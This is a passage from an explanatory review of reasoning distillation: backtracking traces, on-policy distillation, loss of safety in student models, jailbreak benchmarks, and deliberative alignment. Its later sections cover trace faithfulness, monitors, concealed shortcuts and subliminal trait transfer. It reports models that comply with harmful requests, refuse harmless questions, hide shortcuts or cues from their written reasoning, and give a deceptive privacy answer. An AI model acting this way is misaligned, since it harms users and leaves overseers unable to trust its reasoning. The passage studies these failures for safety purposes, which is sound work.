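After training on traces with all four behaviours, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's result of about 60%. With the empty or padded traces, it stayed at 30 to 35%, about the same as without preparation. Traces with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones.

This is the best evidence that a copied habit can become useful. The traces with wrong answers contained no correct solutions to copy, and the padded traces show that extra room to write wasn't enough by itself. Reinforcement learning also changed the mix of habits. After Llama had learned all four by imitation, backtracking and verification became more common while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined, because the reward favoured the habits that helped in this game.

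A model can also keep checking its work after it stops describing the checks. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another without commenting on them, so a count of verification phrases would have missed much of its checking.

Chandra and colleagues found that wrong Countdown solutions were only about half as useful as correct ones, but they tested their student models straight after imitation. Practice may have removed that difference in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments also used different models and traces, so this comparison is only suggestive.

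Countdown is a favourable case, because a model can check an answer by comparing it with the target. The starting traces also came from the same game, so Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages rich in the four behaviours. It again caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a version trained on pages with few of these behaviours did not. The model therefore doesn't have to learn the habits from Countdown, although the researchers still measured the benefit there.

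*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same obstacle. Its base models couldn't backtrack meaningfully, so the researchers had to teach them to do so by imitation before reinforcement learning could improve the skill. Student models already trained on R1's traces didn't need this step.

### How much backtracking to start with

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of wrong turns in the starting traces. They used three kinds of puzzle: Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the model has to infer the rule that changes one row of numbers into another. A program wrote traces with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound step. The students imitated these traces and then practised with reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

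| Wrong turns per starting trace | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| None | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| One | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the starting traces. The Countdown result is the most convincing, because one wrong turn was also best for a larger Qwen model, a Llama model and the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The Sudoku scores are erratic. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.8% with one wrong turn and 28.0% with ten, so the smaller model's scores of zero probably came from unstable training. The three puzzles also differ in many ways besides difficulty.

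The wrong turns were deliberate, like the errors in Reflection 70B's training data. On Arc-1D, where a student can often apply the right rule directly, learning to take a wrong turn first may have made it less accurate.

Without starting traces, reinforcement learning made no progress on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, which an attempt earned for using the right format.

Traces that ended in wrong answers were again useful on most tasks. But when Cai and colleagues paired each puzzle with the trace and answer from a different puzzle, reinforcement learning barely improved performance before stalling. Models in the maze experiments learned well from swapped traces, but they still saw the correct path for each maze, whereas nothing in Cai and colleagues' shuffled data connected the answer to the question.

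Practice can also change how a student searches. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained a model on the traces of a fixed search procedure for Countdown. After reinforcement learning, the model's number of mistakes per problem no longer matched the procedure's. The paper interprets this as the model discovering new strategies.

### A teacher that scores the student's own work

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* uses on-policy distillation, which combines practice on the student's own text with detailed feedback from a teacher. The student writes an answer, mistakes included. Each token's score is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the student's. Training updates the student's weights using these scores, and the updated student then writes new answers.

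Suppose that in the multiplication example the student gave "360" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.03. The score is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3. The total of 428 scores close to zero, because both models give it a high probability after 360 and 68. The false "= 17" in the check gets a large penalty, since 428 ÷ 24 is about 17.8. The student is learning to check a wrong answer, something the teacher's traces never included. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly describes the student as determining where the scoring happens and the teacher as supplying the target probabilities there.

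Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. This locates errors much more precisely than a single reward does, but a mistake that the teacher would also make gets no penalty.

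Alibaba used this method for its smaller Qwen3 models, after an initial round of imitation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning from a common starting point:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

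As with R1's students, the hours don't include training the teacher. According to the report, distillation from a teacher's probabilities also raised pass@64, so the student may have learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable on those it could already solve.

In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, imitation on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The lab estimated that plain imitation would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, but this is an extrapolation that nobody tested. By that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the compute if the teacher's traces already existed, and about a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them.

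The teacher in that experiment was Qwen3-8B, which did slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B comes from the same base model as the student, so the result fits the finding in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that a shared origin makes a teacher more effective.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which a student can then learn quickly. In another run, a student came close to its teacher's AIME score after practising on a single mathematics problem, so it can't have learned much from the problem's content.

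The method can fail. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student practised on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. Its accuracy rose, collapsed midway through training, then partly recovered but stayed below the teacher's.

Developers have nonetheless adopted it widely. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers this way. Laboratories' shared reason for using it is that a teacher can score every token, while a reward is one number for the whole attempt.

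### Traces fitted to the student

Developers can also keep ordinary imitation but use traces closer to what the student would write. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, start from the student's own attempts at questions that require combining facts from several passages. Another model edits the attempts to fit the evidence, and is given the right answer when an attempt is wrong. The program then keeps the candidate trace that leads a frozen version of the student to assign the highest probability to the right answer.

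Qwen3-8B trained on questions from one benchmark, MuSiQue. The researchers also tested it on another, 2Wiki:

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Edited and selected traces | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Training on the edited traces beat training on plain answers by only 2.2 points on MuSiQue, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 questions, but by more than 20 points on 2Wiki. The student trained on answers alone had improved at MuSiQue and become slightly worse at similar questions from elsewhere, so testing only on the training benchmark would have missed most of the benefit of the traces. The traces may not explain the whole gain, because the method also gave the final answers extra weight in the loss.

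In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept the teacher's answers but changed the style of the reasoning. The student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, learned from 5,000 examples of programming work by the teacher, Anthropic's Fable 5. Replacing Fable 5's reasoning with Qwen-style reasoning raised the student's scores on two programming tests, from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+.

Each result comes from one training run. The student that learned from Fable 5's own reasoning swung between 66.5% and 33.5% on HumanEval+ during training, so a final lead of 3.7 points there means little. The lead on MBPP+ is more credible because it held at all five checkpoints. Wang suspects that the familiar style made the reasoning easier to learn, but the experiment doesn't separate style from other differences between the traces. Familiarity alone isn't enough, since genuine traces and answers from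 Qwen3.8-Max, a model in the student's own family, produced only 47.0% and 24.6%.

Traces that are easy to learn may also be poor preparation for later practice. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that students trained on the shortest examples, which were closest to their own writing, improved faster than students trained on a random selection but scored lower after reinforcement learning. Neither *Beyond the Answer* nor *TraceForge* gives results after reinforcement learning, so the gains they report might not survive it.

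### Testing before and after practice

In one of Kang and colleagues' setups, a Llama model's score after imitation explained only 43% of the variation in its score after reinforcement learning. Eight passes over the same examples gave higher scores after imitation than two passes, but lower scores after reinforcement learning. A high score after imitation can therefore overstate how well a student model is prepared for reinforcement learning.

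A low score after imitation can understate how well a model will do after reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on solutions to the school word problems in GSM8K. They introduced errors of kinds they had seen a model make and varied how many solutions contained them. A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After imitation, accuracy was 43.6% with clean solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, both groups reached about 60%.

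Without prior imitation, the model reached only 35% after reinforcement learning, so even the corrupted solutions had given it something useful. Misra and colleagues argue that this was the form of a worked solution. Their most extreme test used eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and the model reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning. With eight correct sums, it reached 60.9%. The gap is probably due to chance, since false sums can hardly be better lessons than true ones.

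Across all their training sets, scores before and after reinforcement learning were uncorrelated. This is partly because nearly every model recovered to about 60%, which left little variation to predict. The result also comes from one small model and easy problems, for which an orderly layout may be most of what the model needs. On Countdown, which requires search, Gandhi and colleagues' empty traces didn't help.

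In September 2026, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues likewise found that student models that look weak straight after imitation can recover through reinforcement learning (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

A test taken right after imitation can therefore miss part of what the student gained from its teacher. The final score alone doesn't isolate that gain either, since most of the student's ability may come from reinforcement learning. A fairer measure is the difference in final scores between two students given the same reinforcement learning, one with imitation beforehand and one without. In Misra and colleagues' experiment, that difference was about 25 points, whether the imitated solutions were clean or corrupted.

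Running reinforcement learning on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Kang and colleagues looked for ways to predict the outcome beforehand. The student's loss on held-out reasoning examples was a better predictor than its accuracy, and so was pass@k with a large k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k makes sense as a predictor because reinforcement learning can only reward a solution that the student finds in at least one of its attempts.

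## Whether refusals and harm avoidance survive distillation

Chat models usually learn to refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic or biased text during safety training, after pretraining. A student can copy these behaviours. The models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 became less toxic because the answers they copied included its refusals. But most sets of reasoning traces come from mathematics and programming problems, which give the teacher nothing to refuse, so they contain no refusals for a student to imitate.

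Imitation can also weaken refusals that the student already had, because it changes the same weights and the loss has no term for preserving old behaviour. Researchers had found by 2023 that fine-tuning can make a chat model less safe even when nobody intends it, according to Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*

### R1 and its students

DeepSeek trained R1 for safety in a second stage of reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). DeepSeek documents no such training for the six students. The traces used to train them came from an intermediate version of R1, so they may not reflect the safety stage at all.

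Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, provided an early comparison of R1 with its students. They used 310 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT and 250 adversarial prompts from another, WildJailbreak. A classifier that agreed with human raters 88% of the time judged the responses. These are the percentages it called safe:

| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
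| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 84.7 | 62.8 |

Every student was far less safe than R1 on the plain harmful requests. R1 itself did poorly on the adversarial prompts, so there was little robustness to copy, and its largest student did slightly better than R1 on them.

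Distillation did not remove refusals from most of these students, since five of the six started from models that had only been through pretraining and had no safety training to lose. DeepSeek built the sixth, a 70-billion-parameter student, on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.3, and this student did become moderately less safe. When GPT-4o compared 350 pairs of responses, it judged the original Llama safer in 45.7% of cases and the student safer in 32.3%.

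Sky-T1, a student trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ, gave safe responses to 51.4% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 97.1% for its teacher. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 99.4% on the same benchmark for Sky-T1's starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The version of Sky-T1 that Jiang and colleagues tested had also been trained to shorten its reasoning, so imitation may not account for the whole drop.

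Testing a single response understates the problem, because a user can ask again. If responses are independent and each is safe with probability p, then all k are safe with probability pᵏ. On 60 of the requests, the 70-billion-parameter student was safe 60.0% of the time, so independence would predict five safe responses in a row 8% of the time. The measured figure was 33.3%, because the student was consistently safe on some requests and consistently unsafe on others. R1's rate fell from 93.7% for one response to 78.3% for all five. In mathematics, one success in many attempts can show that a model has an ability, but a single unsafe response may be enough to cause harm.

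The students had some ability to refuse. When a program made them skip the trace and answer at once, they gave safe responses to between 95.2% and 99.7% of the StrongREJECT requests. Part of this gain comes from having no trace to judge, since some traces contained harmful material that the answer left out. But even when the classifier judged only the answers, R1 and its students were safe about 64% of the time with their usual traces. Writing a trace first evidently made the students less likely to refuse.

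Jiang and colleagues also made the students think longer by adding "Wait", a technique from s1. This raised the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT from 19.2% to 31.0% for the smallest student and from 55.3% to 86.9% for the largest. On WildJailbreak, however, that share rose by only 6 percentage points for the largest student.

### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy

Kini and colleagues looked beyond refusals in June 2026. They compared four of R1's students with instruction-tuned models from the same families, and also tested three smaller versions of s1.1, the model trained on 1,000 of R1's traces. These are group averages, in per cent:

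| Measure | Instruction-tuned | R1's students | s1.1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 | 41.93 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 13.46 | 13.77 | 40.89 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 | 4.46 |
| Privacy leaks, after protective examples | 22.36 | 5.12 | 82.72 |
| Refusal of harmless moral questions | 0.52 | 32.00 | 82.73 |
| Refusal of questions about events after training | 24.52 | 8.15 | 77.39 |

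The results for R1's students are mixed. Toxicity hardly changed, and the 2.6-point difference under neutral instructions means little because the two groups contain different mixes of model sizes. Stereotyping doubled. Privacy improved even in the adversarial version of the test, where leaks fell from 96.53% to 49.70%, so the students weren't just following the protective examples.

The worst result was on harmful requests, where the safety score fell from about 80% for the instruction-tuned models to 20% for R1's students. Yet those students also refused almost a third of harmless moral questions. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, lists this kind of failure as "safety-boundary loss", in which a student keeps its teacher's style of refusal but not its ability to tell which requests to refuse.

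The s1.1 models did much worse on most measures, although they had trained on only a thousand examples. DeepSeek's much larger set also covered general tasks, which may have preserved more ordinary behaviour. Training may instead have damaged the s1.1 models more generally, since they answered almost no news questions correctly, even about events from before their training ended, and small student models often learn badly from long traces. A model damaged this way may refuse or produce offensive text without having learned any consistent response to harm.

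Kini and colleagues suggest that these changes reflect how far a model has drifted from its instruction-tuned counterpart. For a prompt x, they measure drift as the average, over responses y that the reasoning model writes, of

log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x)

where P is the probability under the reasoning model and Q under the instruction-tuned one. On harmless moral questions, the drift was about 410 for the smallest s1.1 model and 27 for R1's student of the same size, which fits their results. But on toxicity prompts, R1's student had drifted slightly further than a model trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), while toxicity averaged 20% for R1's students and 31% for the reinforcement-learning group. Drift also adds up over a response, so a difference of 0.1 per token gives 300 over 3,000 tokens. A high value may only show that the model writes long traces.

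### Where a student decides to refuse

An ordinary chat model has to decide within its first few words whether to refuse a request or comply. A reasoning model could weigh the request throughout its reasoning trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether it does, using 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Each of four models wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same trace, so the trace helps determine whether the model refuses.

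The researchers then took the 32 prompts for which the choice of trace mattered most, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model continue ten times from every cut. For the student that DeepSeek built on Llama-3.1-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one prompt, 15 continuations from one opening sentence had an average compliance score of 0.00, while those from another with nearly the same meaning averaged 0.98. The same two opening sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

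This looks like a habit that both students picked up from R1's traces, where certain openings probably came before refusals more often than others. If so, the students learned which words go with refusing and relied on them instead of assessing the request. The 32 prompts were unusual by design, though, and the method provides little evidence about requests that the student always refuses.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually over the trace. Unlike the students, it had received safety training in reasoning about a written policy, but it also differs from them in size, design and the use of reinforcement learning.

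A student doesn't need its own reinforcement learning to refuse reliably. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, which learned its reasoning by distillation alone, refused more readily than R1's students. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B with both imitation and on-policy distillation, using a teacher that had finished a general round of reinforcement learning.

### Teaching a student to consult a policy

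If students learn reasoning from traces, a developer could give them traces that reason about safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this method, which the company used for its o-series models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model a set of prompts along with the relevant parts of a written safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering.
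3. Discard poor responses, remove the policy from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on what remains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the policy.

The policy is missing during fine-tuning, but the traces still refer to it, so the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to apply it. In OpenAI's version, the model learns from its own traces. The company reports that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. However, comparing finished models doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

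Wang and colleagues applied the imitation stage to R1's students. They reduced 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources to 41,000 distinct ones, wrote policies for eight categories of harm, and had R1 answer each request with the relevant policy in view. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, for use of the right rules and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers chose a varied 1,000 of these, called STAR-1. The table gives average scores on four safety tests and five reasoning tests:

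| R1's student | Safety before | Safety after | Instruction-tuned model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 80.7 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 86.5 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

A thousand examples were again enough, this time to make every student safer than its instruction-tuned counterpart. So the students' earlier failures aren't evidence that imitation can't teach refusals. But the finished R1 was given a policy when it wrote these traces, whereas an intermediate version wrote the traces the students were first trained on. The gain could therefore come from a safer teacher, the policy or the choice of prompts.

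Researchers call the accompanying loss of reasoning skill the "safety tax". Here it averaged 1.1 points, which is small enough to be noise, but it can be much larger. Jiang and colleagues trained R1's 7-billion-parameter student on 40,000 safe answers from GPT-3.5 without reasoning traces. Safety on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, but the programming score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. With 40,000 safe responses that included traces, the LiveCodeBench score was 39.6%, but safety reached only 53.4%. The student apparently keeps its reasoning skill when the safety examples include traces, as its other work does.

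The choice of teacher also affects how much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training students on safety traces they had written themselves cut Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful responses from 19.6% to 4.5%. Traces from a model in another family reduced the students' reasoning ability somewhat, even when that model was about the same size.

### When copying safe answers backfires

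A student can become less safe by imitating a safe teacher. In February 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three instruction-tuned students on its answers, without its reasoning. The first three columns after the students' names give the percentage of unsafe responses on a separate multilingual test, where o1-mini scored 3.1%:

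| Student | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only | GSM8K before | GSM8K, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's increase could be due to chance. Three larger students also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. The losses on the GSM8K word problems are another case of the safety tax.

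Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. About a third of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" responses, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. Training on these may have blurred the distinction the students learned between what to answer and what to refuse. The students may also have amplified the teacher's occasional failures. Narrow fine-tuning may have overwritten some of the students' earlier safety training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

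The researchers directly tested only the first cause. When they kept only the simple refusals in the training data, two students became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma's decline in safety shrank by more than half. The smaller training set may have contributed, but less data alone can't explain an improvement over the starting model. Performance on the word problems did not recover similarly, so forgetting may well explain the lost reasoning skill.

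The missing reasoning probably made the boundary responses harder to learn from. When o1-mini discusses a dangerous subject, it can first reason about what is safe to say. The student is trained only on the answer, so it may learn to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. But copying answers alone isn't always harmful. Wang and colleagues removed the traces from STAR-1 and trained ordinary instruction-tuned models on the remaining answers. Average safety for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 80.7% to 97.5%, higher than with the traces. Wang and colleagues had kept only answers that received full marks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used o1-mini's answers unfiltered.

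### Deep or shallow refusals

Removing the safety reasoning from STAR-1 made R1's students less safe. Average safety fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the smallest student and from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. *ThinkSafe* found a similar loss in two students, but not in a smaller one with 0.6 billion parameters. The safety reasoning therefore helps somewhat in models that write traces anyway. A student trained only on final answers still has to write a trace when it receives a harmful request, but it hasn't been taught what that trace should contain.

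Students that copy refusals also refuse some unfamiliar prompts. Training on STAR-1 raised the 7-billion-parameter student's safety on WildJailbreak from 50.0% to 87.6%. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, gave instruction-tuned students safety traces for the 41,000 requests that STAR-1 came from. Under an adaptive attack, the rate of harmful responses fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama-3.2-1B.

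The students are much worse at recognising harmless requests. After training on STAR-1, two students answered 68.9% of safe questions that sounded dangerous. Adding 915 similar harmless questions to the training set raised this to 78.1% but lowered average safety from 94.0% to 90.3%. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) attributes such errors to explicit lists of rules, which push a model towards matching requests to rules. In its experiments, learning from varied cases reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals.

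Refusals can depend on the format of the training text. Chat models normally receive each message inside a template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation weakened safety most when teacher and student both used the template. Removing it from either model avoided most of the loss. The template carries no information about harm, so a refusal that depends on it is shallow in at least that respect.

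Students' safety behaviour is also unreliable. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and found that, in many cases where a student's single response had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses also left the student's internal state closer to that of its starting model. Choosing the response least like the starting model cut the rate of harmful responses by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores by about 8% on GSM8K and 11% on a general knowledge test. This method made almost no difference for ordinary instruction-tuned models. It still cut the rate by 22% to 48% after the students had gone through reinforcement learning with a safety reward, so that training had not fully replaced the starting model's behaviour.

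## Whether honest reasoning and hidden traits pass to the student

A tester can read a student's answer to see whether it refuses a request. It is harder to tell whether the student's trace gives the real reasons for the answer, or whether the student has picked up a preference that its training data never mentions. Overseers want honest reasoning to pass from teacher to student because they could then detect misbehaviour by reading traces, but hidden preferences might also pass to the student without anyone intending it.

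### The hint test

A trace is faithful if it reports what in fact led the model to its answer. Researchers can't read a model's reasons off its weights, so they plant a reason and look for it in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers the question without any hint.
2. It answers again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
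3. If the answer changes to the option in the cue, Young counts the cue as having influenced it.
4. For these answers only, another model judges whether the trace acknowledges relying on the cue.

The six kinds of cue come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. According to Young, that study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them in its traces less than 2% of the time.

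The models Young tested acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it influenced. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended on the cue, at 79.4% when models used a stolen answer key and 35.5% when they followed a claim about their own earlier answer.

The absolute rates are unreliable. R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 98.9% with a combination of keyword rules and three other models.

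Comparing a student with its teacher under the same cues and the same judge would avoid most of these problems. Young tested R1 but none of its students, so the results don't show whether imitation preserves faithfulness. They do suggest that a student's size is a poor guide to its faithfulness, because the number of active parameters explained only about 7% of the variation between models. Wang, whose paper describes "safety-boundary loss", also lists faithful reasoning among the things a student can lose while matching its teacher's score, but Wang collects other researchers' evidence and does not test a student.

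The test also has trouble with answers that would have changed anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out how much this matters. Let p₀ be the chance that the model gives the cued answer without the cue, and p₁ the chance with it. The cue then caused at least this share of the cued answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a monitor, meaning a model that reads the traces, reports the cue's influence in a share T of the cued answers. Among the answers that the cue really caused, its detection rate lies between

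(T + R − 1) / R and T / R

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If p₀ is 0.2, p₁ is 0.6 and T is 0.5, then R is two thirds, and the monitor catches somewhere between 25% and 75% of the answers that the cue caused. More samples won't narrow that range.

### Candid traces as a learned style

Whether a trace is faithful depends on both the trace and the computation behind it, and imitation copies only the trace. Suppose a teacher's traces often say "The note suggests B, and I can't rule it out, so I'll choose B." A student can learn to write that sentence whenever a question comes with a note. If the student would have chosen B without the note, that explanation is false. The student may also follow a kind of cue that the traces never covered, such as the favoured option always being placed first, and write an ordinary derivation that doesn't mention it. The hint test can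 detect this omission but not the false explanation, because it covers only answers that changed when the hint was added.

The maze models trained on swapped traces had this kind of gap, because their written searches did not lead to the paths they gave as answers.

Even so, imitation can make traces easier to monitor. Fu and colleagues gave a frozen copy of each student private guidance to describe how it used or rejected a cue. They screened the resulting traces and trained the student on them without the guidance. Their score multiplies the monitor's detection rate by its rate of correctly raising no alarm, and they calculate it with both the upper and the lower limit for detection. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor:

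| Student | Score with upper limit | Score with lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.9 → 83.0 | 69.4 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5 → 75.5 | 68.3 → 72.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 45.8 → 65.3 | 36.6 → 50.6 |

Scores also rose with two other monitors. However, the teacher was the student's own starting model, so the experiment doesn't show that candour passes from a different model. Fu and colleagues say that the gains don't establish greater faithfulness, and they didn't test students told to conceal their reasons.

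In one of their examples, Qwen3.5-9B has to choose the main selling point for a VPN app that secretly collects user data, under pressure to get more downloads. Before training, the model rejects the pressure to deceive in its trace but still advertises privacy in its answer. After training, its trace gives the need for downloads as the reason for advertising privacy. This makes the problem easier for a monitor to spot, but the answer is just as misleading.

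Fu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which brought Mistral's upper-limit score to 76.3. The reward was +4 for following the cue and saying so, −2 for doing only one of these, and 0 for doing neither. On the deception tasks, a model therefore gets a higher reward for openly deceiving than for declining to deceive. A developer who used this method would need to check the model's behaviour as well as its reasoning traces.

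### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also make a model less candid in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

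Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts rose by the same amount, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run without the penalty on traces, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

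Google didn't train a student on these traces, so we can only infer what one would learn. A student that imitated traces from the end of the run would see many shortcuts next to reasoning that doesn't mention them, and would probably learn both to take shortcuts and to leave them out of its reasoning. It wouldn't learn from the text that training had once penalized the missing words, and it could omit them without aiming to hide anything.

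Filtering could make this worse. A filter that removed every trace that openly mentions its shortcut would take out 636 of 1,000 shortcut traces from the end of the run. The student would then learn only from the 364 that don't openly mention it.

### Traits in unrelated data

When a model silently takes a shortcut, the solution still contains the evidence, even if the trace leaves it out. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in *Subliminal Learning*. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generated lists of numbers, code or reasoning traces that had nothing to do with the trait. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest, and the student still acquired the trait.

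Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher, instructed to love wolves, continued lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and separators, and the student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples without seeing the instruction. After training, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%.

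A small invented model shows how a hidden trait can pass to the student. The model has two weights, a and b. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for wolves is a. Training the teacher to like wolves raises a by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match that number. Gradient descent raises both weights by 0.5, so the student's liking for wolves rises by 0.5, even though it was trained only to match a number.

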